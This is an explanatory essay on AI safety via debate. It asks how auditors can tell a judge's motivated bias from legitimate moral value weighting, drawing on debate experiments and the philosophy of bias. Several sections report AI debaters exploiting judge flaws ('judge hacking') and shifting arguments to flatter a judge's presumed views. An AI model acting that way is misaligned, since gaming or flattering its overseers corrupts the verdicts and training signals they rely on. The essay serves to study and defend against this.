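# Separating motivated bias from legitimate value weighting in the judging of moral debates

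## What moral debate judging is and why there is no answer key

AI safety by debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a language model, reads the exchange and names a winner. Developers can use the verdict for oversight, to decide whether to trust an answer or allow an action. They can also use it as a training signal by rewarding the winning system, which makes that system more likely to argue the same way next time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a source of such rewards.

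A moral debate is a debate of this kind about a contested question of right and wrong, such as whether a doctor may lie to spare a dying patient. In this example, the patient has a few days left and asks whether the last treatment worked. It did not, and the doctor expects the truth to cause only distress. The mercy debater argues that the doctor may say it worked, and the honesty debater disagrees. A judge has to pick one of them, and somebody then has to decide whether the judge picked for good reasons.

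### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning.

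"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a vacation, where one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this and does not need to hear every argument for either place. If both debaters are strong, each picks the line of argument most likely to win, so the single line they follow is evidence about all the lines they left out.

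The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm H that returns true or false replaces the judge. In a debate of two statements about a question q, the first debater wins if there is a statement x for which H(q, x, y) is true for every reply y. With more rounds, perfect players can settle questions far too hard for H to answer alone. But H still decides who wins, and the analysis assumes that the judge is limited but makes no errors. If H has a fault, perfect play leads to whatever answer the fault favours.

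### Why a systematic error is worse than a random one

Real judges make errors, and how much harm they do depends on the kind of error. Let p be the chance that an argument strategy would win before a faultless judge. If the actual judge flips one verdict in ten at random, that chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. A strategy that should win 90% of the time now wins 82%, and one that should win 60% wins 58%. The better strategy still wins more often, so training becomes noisier and slower but still favors it.

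Now suppose that the judge instead adds 20 percentage points to any debater's chance of winning if they flatter a certain belief. An honest case with a 60% chance of winning then does worse than a flattering one that would otherwise have a 50% chance, because the flattery raises that chance to 70%. Debaters that train on thousands of such verdicts will learn to flatter the belief, even if nobody intended it.

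A small version of this appeared in the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran. Their judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes showed little pattern. Then two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, so debate helped a great deal. But the lies that still worked were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, because the judge was easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. This was probably because debaters weren't allowed to reveal blank pixels, so the honest one couldn't show a gap where an 8 would have ink. The lying debater could find this flaw by searching for winning moves, without understanding why they worked.

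Researchers now call this judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. It also cites training experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which debaters trained with a weaker model as judge improved at mathematics but also learned to hack the judge.

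Some of these weaknesses partly cancel out. If a judge likes a confident tone, both debaters can adopt one. A judge who wants a particular conclusion is a harder problem, because only the debater arguing for it gains. In the original game, the debaters also choose their own answers, so both have reason to move towards the conclusion the judge wants. If both do, nobody argues against it.

### Scoring a judge when the answer is known

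In factual debates, researchers can measure judge error by counting wrong answers. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with one true statement in each pair, and had an AI model argue both sides. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI expert argued for one answer without an opponent, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy the same way for judges with strong prior views about COVID-19.

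All these figures depend on an answer key, an agreed correct answer used to score verdicts. With a key, bias means that the judge errs more often in one direction than in the other.

The doctor's question has no answer key. An auditor could substitute a majority vote, a panel of medical ethicists or their own opinion, but the score would then measure only agreement with that substitute. A judge who dissents because she values honesty over comfort would count as mistaken, even though whether she is mistaken is still in dispute.

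In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) write that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, since developers who had one would train on it directly. Without such a source, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the correct answer. They define the correct answer as what a person would say after learning of their own biases, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody can carry out the procedure, and Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing even at the end of it. They cite Graham and colleagues, who argue that political views differ because people place different weights on the same basic moral considerations.

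Irving and Askell advise beginning with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, then moving towards questions that involve values. This is a sensible start, but skill at spotting a false claim about supersonic aircraft may not carry over to the doctor's case, and they list the transfer of judging ability between domains as an open question. The founding paper has a related gap. Irving and colleagues wonder whether debate can talk people out of "initially wrong moral sentiments" and call for experiments on moral questions with biased judges, but such experiments require a way to tell which sentiments are wrong.

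### Two judges and what their verdicts hide

Value weighting is how much a judge lets each moral consideration count relative to the others. Motivated bias is a distortion of judgment caused by the judge's wish to reach or avoid a particular conclusion. Identity-protective cognition is motivated bias that serves the judge's standing in a group or loyalty to it.

Suppose two people, Ines and Tom, judge the doctor debate. Ines thinks patients' trust in what doctors tell them matters more than a few days of comfort, so she rules for the honesty debater. Tom would otherwise lean the same way, but the mercy debater has presented the lie as the position of Tom's political party. Tom does not want to side against his party, so he rules for the mercy debater.

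In a hypothetical model, each judge has a weight h for honesty, a weight m for sparing distress, and a bonus b for the mercy debater if that debater seems to belong to the judge's camp. The judge rules for the mercy debater when m − h + b is greater than zero.

| Judge | h | m | b | m − h + b | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 7 | 5 | 0 | −2 | The doctor may not lie |
| Tom | 6 | 5 | 3 | +2 | The doctor may lie |
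| Lena | 5 | 7 | 0 | +2 | The doctor may lie |

Lena has no party and cares more about comfort than about candour. She and Tom return the same verdict by the same margin, so even a confidence rating would not tell them apart. Without his bonus, Tom's total would be −1, and he would reach the same verdict as Ines. An auditor who sees only the three verdicts and suspects the odd one out will suspect Ines.

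Asking for reasons is of limited help, because Tom can write the same justification as Lena, word for word, and may believe it. A language model's justification can also differ from the reasoning it gave before its verdict. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clear answer and compared the reasoning before each verdict with the justification after it. For every model whose reasoning they could score, the main type of argument changed between the two on at least 20% of the dilemmas. They also asked the models critical questions and graded how well each model defended its verdict, whatever the verdict was. A good case for mercy and a good case for honesty can therefore both score highly, and Tom would pass too if he were articulate.

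A long record of party-line verdicts would not prove the judge biased either. People often join a party because they already weigh values the way it does, and a judge who joined for that reason would side with the party in debate after debate even without bias.

The difference matters a good deal for training. Debaters rewarded by Ines learn to give honesty proper weight, which is arguably why a developer would want a human judge, while debaters rewarded by Tom learn to mention his party. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model judge to want a particular conclusion, but its verdicts can follow the same pattern as Tom's and reward the same tricks.

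### What experiments on moral and subjective debates have measured

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers. Among the few that don't, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to moral debate with a separate judge. It started with 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which four debater models held a steady view when the wording changed. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate.

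Before some debates, the researchers described a judge to a debater whose own view conflicted with the judge's outlook, then let the debater choose a side. Debaters often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, and switched far less without the description. This is the drift one would fear from a judge like Tom. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more often in all but one pairing. Carro and colleagues call this a judge bias, but some of the advantage may come from better arguments, because the second speaker has an extra chance to reply. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the view they already held.

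Over repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side 85.9% of the time when debaters spoke in turn and 84.5% when they spoke simultaneously, largely regardless of who was arguing. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. They may be right, but the experiment did not measure those beliefs beforehand, and the same consistency could come from firm values or from questions on which one side has the better case.

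*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) studied the debaters' confidence. Ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions, and after each speech they privately estimated their chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or more. The two chances must add up to 100%, so we can tell without an answer key that at least one estimate was too high.

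In that study, a jury of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates. The judges may have been biased against motions, or the opposition may have had the easier case. Prasad and Nguyen had no ground truth to check the verdicts against, so they left the verdicts out of their main findings.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) reports by far the largest of these experiments, with more than 30,000 debates. The study used 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. Models then spent up to four rounds debating who was to blame. When they answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6 to 3.1% of dilemmas, depending on its opponent, while Claude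 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28 to 41%. When they answered in turn, GPT-4.1 conformed the most of the three. Its debates with Claude ended in agreement after one round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. A fixed set of values is unlikely to explain both patterns.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also recorded which values the models appealed to. Among debates that began in disagreement, the overlap in values grew by 30 to 60% where the models ended up agreeing, and by only 6 to 17% where they did not. The models may have agreed on a verdict because they had come to share the values behind it, or they may have accepted the verdict for other reasons and then adopted the values that went with it. The data are consistent with both explanations.

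Newer models have surpassed those used in all three experiments, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. More importantly, Henselmans and colleagues point out that none of these studies examined whether the verdicts were justifiable. Nor did any of them test whether a judge's verdict came from the judge's values or from a distortion of them. None used human judges, and in the Reddit debates the debaters were the only judges.

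Irving and Askell describe one case where an error is visible even though the right answer is unknown. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to real employers, randomly assigning each a White-sounding or African American-sounding name, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which of those applicants the employers should have called, but most people would agree that the name should not have decided it. In the doctor debate, likewise, people who disagree about whether the doctor may lie can still agree that Tom's verdict should not depend on which debater claims to speak for his party.

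## Deciding in advance what counts as an error

Calling Tom's verdict biased implies that it violates some standard. The auditor has to name that standard before looking at any verdicts. An auditor who looks at them first will notice which judges keep reaching unwelcome conclusions, and can nearly always find a standard that those judges have broken.

### Bias as a departure from a norm

In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) proposes a general theory in which a bias involves "a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". He compares three archers. One usually hits the target, one misses in every direction, and one has a hitch in his form that makes him miss low and to the left. Only the third resembles a biased person. Kelly uses "genuine norm" to mean a standard that people have good reason to follow, even if nobody follows it or expects others to.

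Because a bias is systematic, a single bad verdict is weak evidence of one, and an auditor needs enough verdicts to see a pattern. The norm also need not be truth, and Kelly's examples include norms of justice, rational choice and respect. A man who is rude to everyone breaks a norm of respect without being biased, but if he is rude mostly to women, he has a sexist bias.

Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends a neutral account, on which a bias is whatever settles a conclusion that the evidence leaves open, whether or not it is a fault. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, and this settles whether a shaded disc seems to bulge or dip. On that account, Ines's high regard for honesty would arguably be a bias, and calling it one would not be a criticism. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many typical cases of bias do not involve evidence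 that leaves the question open. An auditor does not have to resolve this dispute, because Johnson agrees that the neutral account needs a further theory to tell good biases from bad ones, so someone has to name a norm on either account.

In moral debates, truth is useless as the standard for error, though it is the obvious candidate. Suppose an auditor who is certain that doctors may never lie reviews Lena, who sides with mercy in debate after debate. To the auditor, Lena errs in the same direction every time, like the archer with the hitch. Kelly accepts this consequence and argues that in many disagreements we are rationally required to regard our opponents as biased, even if we know nothing about how they reached their views. That helps to explain why accusations of bias so often provoke counter-accusations. Lena could accuse the auditor of bias on the same grounds, so the accusation can't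 settle which of them is biased.

### Recognising bias without knowing the truth

One of Kelly's examples suggests that a person can recognise bias without knowing the right answer. Before a criminal trial begins, a woman is already convinced that the defendant is guilty, because she clearly saw him commit the crime. Her belief is true and reasonable, and she would make an unbiased witness. A court would still keep her off the jury, and it could do so without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. She would violate a norm about how jurors should reach their conclusions, even though her conclusion is correct.

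Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, looks at the reasons people give for thinking an opponent biased. Ballantyne rejects as dogmatic the argument that, since I am right and my opponent is as clever and well informed as I am, only bias can explain the mistake. Anyone could use that argument to dismiss any opponent. An example from the philosopher David Christensen gives a better reason for suspecting bias. A listener at a school music contest thinks Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and turns out to be Aksel's father. The listener can discount the father's opinion without relying on her own ranking, because parents are generally poor judges of their children's performances.

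Ballantyne adds that the inference fails if the father judges such contests professionally and has trained himself not to favour his own students. So the listener needs to know that some factor tends to distort judgments of this kind, that the factor is present, and that nothing she knows of counteracts it.

Tom's party membership plausibly meets these conditions, but so does the membership of a judge who joined because of the party's values. An auditor can use this kind of reasoning to decide where to look, and it can justify keeping Tom away from certain debates. To show that a verdict actually went wrong, the auditor needs a norm whose violations show up in the verdicts themselves.

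### Four norms that people can share

*AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) applies Kelly's ideas to AI systems and lists three ways unequal treatment can be a fault: it can misrepresent the world, be unfair to people, or violate an ideal about how a process should run. The sides in a moral debate often disagree about what counts as unfair, so errors of fact and process are easier to agree on. For a judge, these errors can be defined as breaches of four norms: logical coherence, the judge's own declared principles, the rules of the judging role, and accuracy about facts.

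Coherence is the least demanding standard for identifying errors. If a judge reads the same transcript on Monday and on Friday and rules once for each debater, one of those verdicts must be wrong, provided the question has one right answer. An auditor can use such reversals to calculate a minimum number of errors. If a judge hears 100 debates twice each and reverses on 20 of them, at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong. The real number may be much higher, since a judge can also be wrong both times. Coherence also rules out sets of choices that no single ranking could produce, which is what the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) tests. A judge with any stable set of values can meet this standard, even if those values are appalling. People with opposed moral views can accept it because nobody's moral view requires a contradiction.

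Ties are an exception. If mercy and honesty weigh the same for a judge, and the rules force the judge to name a winner, either verdict is defensible and a reversal is not an error. Johnson recounts Kelly's discussion of Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands between two identical bales of hay and starves unless it treats them differently. The donkey should obviously pick one. But a judge who breaks every tie in favour of the same party is following a pattern that the ties do not explain.

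Under the norm of declared principles, judges err when they depart from standards they have announced. Johnson imagines two evaluators who each reject a woman named Mary from a graduate programme in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. Ms. O professes egalitarian principles but finds Mary somehow less suitable, for reasons that would not survive questioning. By this norm, only Ms. O has made an error. This result is uncomfortable, but it follows from the norm's main advantage, which is that nobody imposes an outside morality on the judge. Even someone who rejects Ms. O's egalitarianism can agree that she failed to apply it.

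People revise their principles, and they often state them more crudely than they hold them. A judge who writes that patients are always owed the truth may have forgotten about patients who ask not to hear it. With language models, it is also unclear which text counts as the declaration. A developer may have trained the model on one set of principles, and the model may give another when someone asks. The auditor should choose one text before the debates start and hold the model to it.

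The rules for judges concern how they reach a verdict. A judge should read both sides, hold them to the same standard, decide on the arguments given and have nothing to gain from the result. Supporters of mercy and supporters of honesty would both want these rules if they did not yet know who would judge. Debaters have different rules, so they are not at fault for being one-sided. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) makes this point about courts, where the verdict can be fair even though nearly every participant is partisan.

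Kelly's juror needs some adjusting to fit a moral debate. A juror should arrive without an opinion on guilt, but a judge of moral debates is there partly because of her moral views. The rule should therefore exclude verdicts that no argument could change, rather than everyone with an opinion about lying. Ines may come to the doctor debate already convinced that trust matters a great deal, as long as a good enough case for mercy could still persuade her.

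Factual accuracy is the norm for everything in the debate that has a verifiable answer. The mercy debater might claim that bad news shortens the lives of dying patients, or the judge might misremember what the honesty debater conceded. Both can be checked without deciding how much honesty matters. The norm does not apply to how much weight a judge gives a fact once the judge has it right.

According to a review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people who once believed the sun goes round the earth were following their evidence, so their mistake was not bias. Likewise, if both debaters repeat the same false statistic, a judge who believes it has done nothing wrong. Judges should therefore be assessed on whether their beliefs fit the evidence available in the debate, rather than on whether those beliefs are true. Reasonable judges can differ where that evidence is thin, and only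 beliefs that contradict strong evidence count as errors.

The same review objects that Kelly's definition is too broad. A basketball referee might always penalise the player with the ball when a defender slides sideways into his path, although the foul is the defender's. If the referee does this to both teams equally, he departs from the rules systematically, yet he seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly responds to such cases by saying that he is sharpening the concept for theoretical use and that some mismatch with ordinary speech is acceptable.

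An auditor can avoid disputes over what counts as motivated bias by establishing separately whether the judge broke a norm and whether a wish for some conclusion explains why. Motivated bias requires both. A broken norm matters even without that motive, because debaters on both sides would soon learn to exploit the judge's errors.

### Where a judge's values belong

Philosophers of science have long studied a similar problem. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Heather Douglas distinguishes two roles for values in research. A value plays a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice, and an indirect role when it only helps to decide how much evidence is enough, given the harm a mistake would do. Douglas allows values a direct role when scientists choose what to study or reject a method as unethical, but only an indirect role when they decide what the evidence shows.

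Suppose a toxicologist believes that a chemical is harmless with probability p. Let A be the harm from wrongly calling it harmless, and B the harm from wrongly calling it harmful. Calling it harmless minimizes expected harm when (1 − p)A is less than pB, or when p is greater than A/(A + B). If the two mistakes are equally bad, p has to exceed 50%. If poisoning people is nine times as bad as losing a useful product, p has to exceed 90%. Her values can legitimately move the threshold in this way. But if she also raised p because she wanted the factory to stay open, she would be treating her values as evidence about the chemical.

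Holman and Wilholt (2022) argue in *The new demarcation problem* that philosophers should stop debating whether science can be free of values and start working out which influences of values are legitimate. In a talk of the same name, Holman adds that "unbiased" can no longer mean "unaffected by the inquirer's values", although some research is plainly distorted. Moral judging starts from the same position, since nobody expects a judge of moral debates to do without values.

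Douglas's rule applies to the factual steps leading to the verdict, but not to the verdict as a whole. The importance of honesty is a direct reason to rule against the doctor, and a judge who refused to use such reasons could not judge at all.

To see how, add one element to the model used for Ines, Tom and Lena. A lie spares distress only if the patient believes it, so let q be the chance that the patient will. The judge now rules for the mercy debater when qm − h + b is greater than zero. Take a judge with no party bonus who gives mercy a weight of 8 and honesty a weight of 6. If the evidence supports a q of 0.6, her total is 4.8 − 6 = −1.2, and the doctor may not lie. If her sympathy for the patient lifts her estimate of q to 0.9, the total is 7.2 − 6 = +1.2, and the doctor may. Nothing is wrong with her weights. The error is that her wish for a merciful answer affected her estimate of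 whether the lie would work. (Some philosophers think there can be moral reasons for factual beliefs, which the section on checking a judge's view of the facts takes up.)

The indirect role of values also applies to moral debates. A judge may want stronger evidence before permitting a lie than before forbidding one, because a dying patient who has been deceived cannot be compensated later. This is legitimate, even though it looks like a double standard, if the judge can say which mistake is worse and applies the same threshold when the party labels are swapped.

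Douglas's distinction alone doesn't exclude Tom's loyalty to his party, since loyalty is a value and values are allowed to be direct reasons in a moral verdict. Loyalty can matter to the case, for example if the doctor has promised the patient never to hide anything. But Tom's loyalty to his party has nothing to do with the doctor or the patient. It is a reason for Tom to want to give a certain verdict, not a reason to think the verdict correct. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind. In moral judging, then, the auditor has to separate considerations about the case from considerations about what the verdict will do for the judge, and can do so in writing with a relevance list.

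### Writing a relevance list

Kelly thinks many charges of bias are charges of violating symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike. By itself the requirement is empty, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a college that admits better-qualified applicants ahead of worse ones, which treats people differently without being biased. The requirement applies only to cases that are alike in the relevant respects, and somebody has to say which respects those are.

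A relevance list does this for one debate or one narrow type of debate. Whoever writes the list goes through the features of the case, the exchange and the judge, and asks whether an honest advocate for either side could appeal to each one. For the doctor debate, the list might look like this.

| Feature | May it affect the verdict? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much distress the truth would cause | Yes | The mercy debater's case depends on it |
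| The effect on other patients' trust in doctors | Yes | The honesty debater's case depends on it |
| What the patient has said about wanting to know | Yes | Both debaters can use it |
| The patient's religion | Only through what the patient needs | Some patients want last rites and have to know in time |
| The doctor is the patient's daughter | The judge decides, and says so beforehand | People disagree about what family ties permit |
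| The patient's race | No | It does not change what the doctor owes |
| Which political party backs either side | No | It has no bearing on the doctor or the patient |
| Which debater spoke last | No | It is an accident of the schedule |
| What the judge stands to gain | No | The judging role excludes it |

The main danger is that the list of exclusions settles the debate in advance. If its author ruled out the effect on other patients' trust, Ines would lose her chief reason, and the case for mercy would win before anyone had spoken. One safeguard is to show the list to both debaters, or to people who hold each view, and to strike any exclusion that would remove a substantial argument. If it is unclear whether a feature should be excluded, judges should be able to consider it. A shorter list catches fewer errors, but those errors are harder to explain away.

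Permitted features can also act as proxies for ones that the list rules out. Johnson calls this the proxy problem and illustrates it with a third evaluator, Dr. R, who rejects Mary purely on her test scores, without knowing her sex. If women score lower because they have had less help preparing, Dr. R's neutral rule reproduces the disadvantage. In the doctor debate, a patient's ability to cope with bad news is a permitted feature, but a judge might infer it from the patient's age or accent. The list can require judges to take evidence about coping from the individual patient's history.

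### Who should write it

Judges will find it hardest to dispute a list of errors they wrote themselves. If Tom has signed a statement that party labels should not count, and his verdicts follow them anyway, he has failed by his own standard. But Mr. T would write a list that permits his prejudice, and sincere judges will also leave out some errors. Kelly argues that introspection is unreliable for finding one's own biases, because people check their views against norms they already hold and naturally find that the two match.

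A panel can do better if its members disagree. If half of them would let the doctor lie and half would not, but they all agree that a feature is irrelevant, excluding it probably does not favour either side. Agreement among like-minded people gives no such assurance. Kelly remarks that Thomas Jefferson praised George Washington's freedom from bias but could not see the biases they shared.

An institution, such as the developer running the debates or a hospital ethics board, has authority over the judge's role. It can publish one list for all judges, which makes their verdicts comparable. But its own interests could bias the list. For example, a developer whose product comforts patients might find reasons to exclude an argument about trust.

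It is probably best to split the work. The institution sets the rules of the role, such as excluding party labels and private gain. A divided panel decides which features of the case are irrelevant. Each judge then writes a statement of principle on whatever the panel left open. The auditor records whether each exclusion came from the institution, the panel or the judge, because that determines what a breach proves.

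*No One Solution to the “New Demarcation Problem”?* (2022), which draws on fifty years of environmental and health policymaking, casts some doubt on deciding the criteria in advance. Scientific advice serves many audiences in many settings, and a single set of criteria may not suit them all. This is a good reason to write separate lists for different kinds of debate and to amend them when they work badly. Amendments should apply only to later debates, so that the auditor doesn't choose the standard after seeing the verdicts.

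### Calling a feature irrelevant is a moral claim

One objection is that a relevance list is itself a set of moral claims. For example, it is a moral claim that the patient's race does not change what the doctor owes, and people have denied it. If so, the auditor still needs a moral answer key, but at an earlier stage.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy gives a more radical form of the objection. He is a particularist, meaning he denies that morality depends on general principles. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he argues that a feature can be a reason for an action in one case, no reason in another, and a reason against in a third. If I borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but that reason disappears if I learn that you stole it from a library. On this view, no feature can be declared irrelevant to all cases in advance. Even political affiliation could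 matter in the doctor debate, if the patient had spent years in a party that campaigns for patients' right to full information.

Defenders of partiality raise a different objection, that people often should favour those close to them. Public Discourse gives the example of a mother who can save only one of two drowning children and lets her own daughter drown because the other child has better prospects. Most people would find her impartiality monstrous. If a lifeguard made the same choice, they would find it tragic but would not blame the lifeguard in the same way. So whose child it is matters a great deal when the mother chooses, but perhaps not at all when the lifeguard does.

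The pool example also contains the best reply to the defenders of partiality, which is that they are talking about what people in a case may do, while the list governs the person judging it. A judge with no tie to either child can rule that the mother should have saved her daughter, and the family tie may affect that ruling. The judge's position is closer to the lifeguard's than to the mother's. Still, the impartiality of judges is a norm like any other. Someone who believes that even judges owe loyalty to their political camp will reject it, and the list contains no argument that would change that person's mind, so in practice they should not take the role.

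Even a judge with excellent moral reasons for favouring one side can be biased. In another example from Public Discourse, terrorists threaten to murder a basketball referee's family unless he fixes a game. Morality may well require him to fix it, but the result would still be useless as a record of who played better. An auditor's finding of bias therefore concerns what the verdict can be used for and doesn't imply that the judge is wicked.

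Particularists can accept a list of excluded features if it covers one narrow type of debate. Dancy denies that any feature is irrelevant in every case, but he can agree that a given feature is irrelevant in this one, and the list requires no more than that. Exclusions can also be presumptions. A judge who thinks that a party label matters in a particular debate may say so and explain why before giving the verdict, and the auditor can then ask whether the judge would accept the same explanation with the parties reversed. Presumptions make the list less strict and give an articulate judge some room to invent excuses.

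The two replies only partly answer the original objection, because logic alone never shows that a double standard is an error. A judge who treats two patients differently because of their race has found a difference between them, and calling this a mistake requires the moral claim that race is irrelevant. So the method needs some moral agreement, though less than a full answer key would require. How much people agree is partly an empirical question, and the next section reports a survey of which features of victims people call irrelevant. Where people disagree about a feature, the auditor can still report that the verdict is an error if the feature is irrelevant.

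### The consistently prejudiced judge

Some judges will pass every test for motivated bias. Suppose Viktor thinks doctors have a duty to tell men the truth but to protect women from it. He writes this down beforehand and applies it in every debate. He reads both sides, gets the facts right and gains nothing from his verdicts. His principles are coherent and he follows them. He also follows the rules of his role, unless someone else has ruled out considering the patient's sex.

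If Viktor explains himself by claiming that women cope worse with bad news, the auditor can check that claim, but has nothing left to check if he drops it and says that women are simply owed less candour. A panel or an institution can rule out the patient's sex as a consideration, and matched cases will then show the breach at once. Viktor will have broken their rule, but he knew what he was doing and made no error by his own standards. The institution has every right to dismiss him, and should say openly that its grounds are moral.

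Equal treatment can also hide bad judging. A judge who gives no weight to any patient's wishes treats all patients alike, so comparing patients will not reveal the error.

A real bias can also go unnoticed when the judge would have given the same verdict without it. If Tom's values already favoured mercy, his party bonus would only add to the margin, and removing the party label would leave the verdict unchanged. An auditor can find the bonus only in debates where Tom's values favour the side his party opposes.

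| Distortion | Norm broken | Test that shows it | Explanation that would excuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite verdicts on the same debate | Coherence | Give the judge the same debate again | The case was a near tie, or the judge changed their mind for a reason |
| Choices that fit no stable ranking | Coherence | GARP, on a series of trade-offs | The judge saw a difference between the options that the auditor did not record |
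| Double standard | Declared principles, or the relevance list | Matched cases | The judge reasonably read a further, relevant difference into one case |
| Verdict follows the speaker's camp | Rules of the role | Remove or swap the source cue | The cue was evidence about whether a factual claim was reliable |
| Verdict that no argument could change | Rules of the role | Vary the strength of the arguments and see whether the verdict ever moves | The arguments never addressed what the judge cares about most |
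| Factual belief bent towards the preferred verdict | Accuracy about facts | Change the moral stakes and keep the evidence the same | The debate contained misleading evidence, or the judge set a higher threshold because one mistake is worse |
| Permitted feature standing in for an excluded one | The relevance list | Vary the two features separately | The permitted feature matters in its own right |
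| Bias that agrees with the judge's values | Rules of the role | None in that debate, only in debates where the two conflict | The judge would have given the same verdict without it |
| Consistently applied, openly declared prejudice | None of the four, unless someone else's list excludes the feature | None that relies only on the judge's own standards | None, because the objection to it is moral |
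| Equal disregard for everyone | None of the four | None | None, because the objection to it is moral |

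## Testing for double standards with matched cases

A judge with a double standard applies a principle to one of two matched cases but not to the other. A single verdict can't reveal this, because the principle itself may be good. For example, a judge might rule that a doctor owes a dying patient the truth, but would have allowed the doctor to lie to a patient with different politics. The auditor therefore has to find out how judges would have ruled on a case they did not see.

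### How to run the test

The auditor starts with a feature that the relevance list rules out and that some judges probably care about more than others. Suppose the panel for the doctor debate has ruled out the patient's political party. The auditor prepares two versions of the transcript. In one, the patient has volunteered for the Red party for thirty years, and in the other, for the Blue party. Everything else stays the same, including the prognosis, the patient's question and the wording of each argument. If the debaters are AI systems, they should argue the case once and the auditor should edit the transcript, because two separate debates would also differ in the quality of their arguments.

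Each judge reads one version, chosen at random. With enough judges, those who read about a Red patient will have similar values, on average, to those who read about a Blue one, so a large difference between their verdicts probably comes from the label. The auditor then makes the same comparison separately for each party's supporters. It is best to ask judges about their politics after the verdict, since asking earlier could stir up the loyalty that the auditor is looking for.

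In the last step, the same judges see both versions and say whether different verdicts would be defensible. Psychologists call judging one version alone "separate evaluation" and judging both together "joint evaluation". Separate evaluation shows what affects verdicts, while joint evaluation shows which differences judges are prepared to defend. Separate evaluation has to come first, because a judge who has seen both versions can guess the purpose of the exercise.

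Suppose the judges went easier on their own side in the separate stage. If they then say that the patient's party should make no difference, the pattern is an error by their own standards. If they defend the difference, they may have noticed something the panel overlooked, and the panel should reconsider the exclusion for later debates. The institution can also insist on the exclusion, but it is then disagreeing with the judges' values, as it did with Viktor's.

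### A worked example

Suppose 200 Red supporters and 200 Blue supporters judge the doctor debate, and half of each group reads each version. The table shows the share who rule that the doctor may lie.

| Judges | Red patient | Blue patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red supporters | 42% | 58% | −16 points |
| Blue supporters | 60% | 46% | +14 points |

Each group is more willing to let the doctor deceive a patient from the other party. The difference in differences is 14 − (−16) = 30 points.

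The standard error indicates how far chance could account for this result. A share p among n judges has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances add because the four sets of judges are separate. The standard error is the square root of (0.42 × 0.58 + 0.58 × 0.42 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.46 × 0.54)/100, which is about 0.099, or 9.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the estimate is 30 ± 19 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, although the true figure could be anywhere from about 11 to 49 points. With 25 judges in each cell instead of 100, similar percentages would give 30 ± 39 points, which would be inconclusive because the interval includes zero. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 15 points needs roughly 350 judges per cell, or 1,400 altogether.

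Value weighting alone would produce a different table. If Red supporters care more about sparing distress, 70% of them might let the doctor lie, whichever party the patient belongs to, compared with 40% of Blue supporters. The groups would then be 30 points apart on both versions, so the difference of differences would be zero. The gap would be a moral disagreement, and the test would give no reason to call either group biased.

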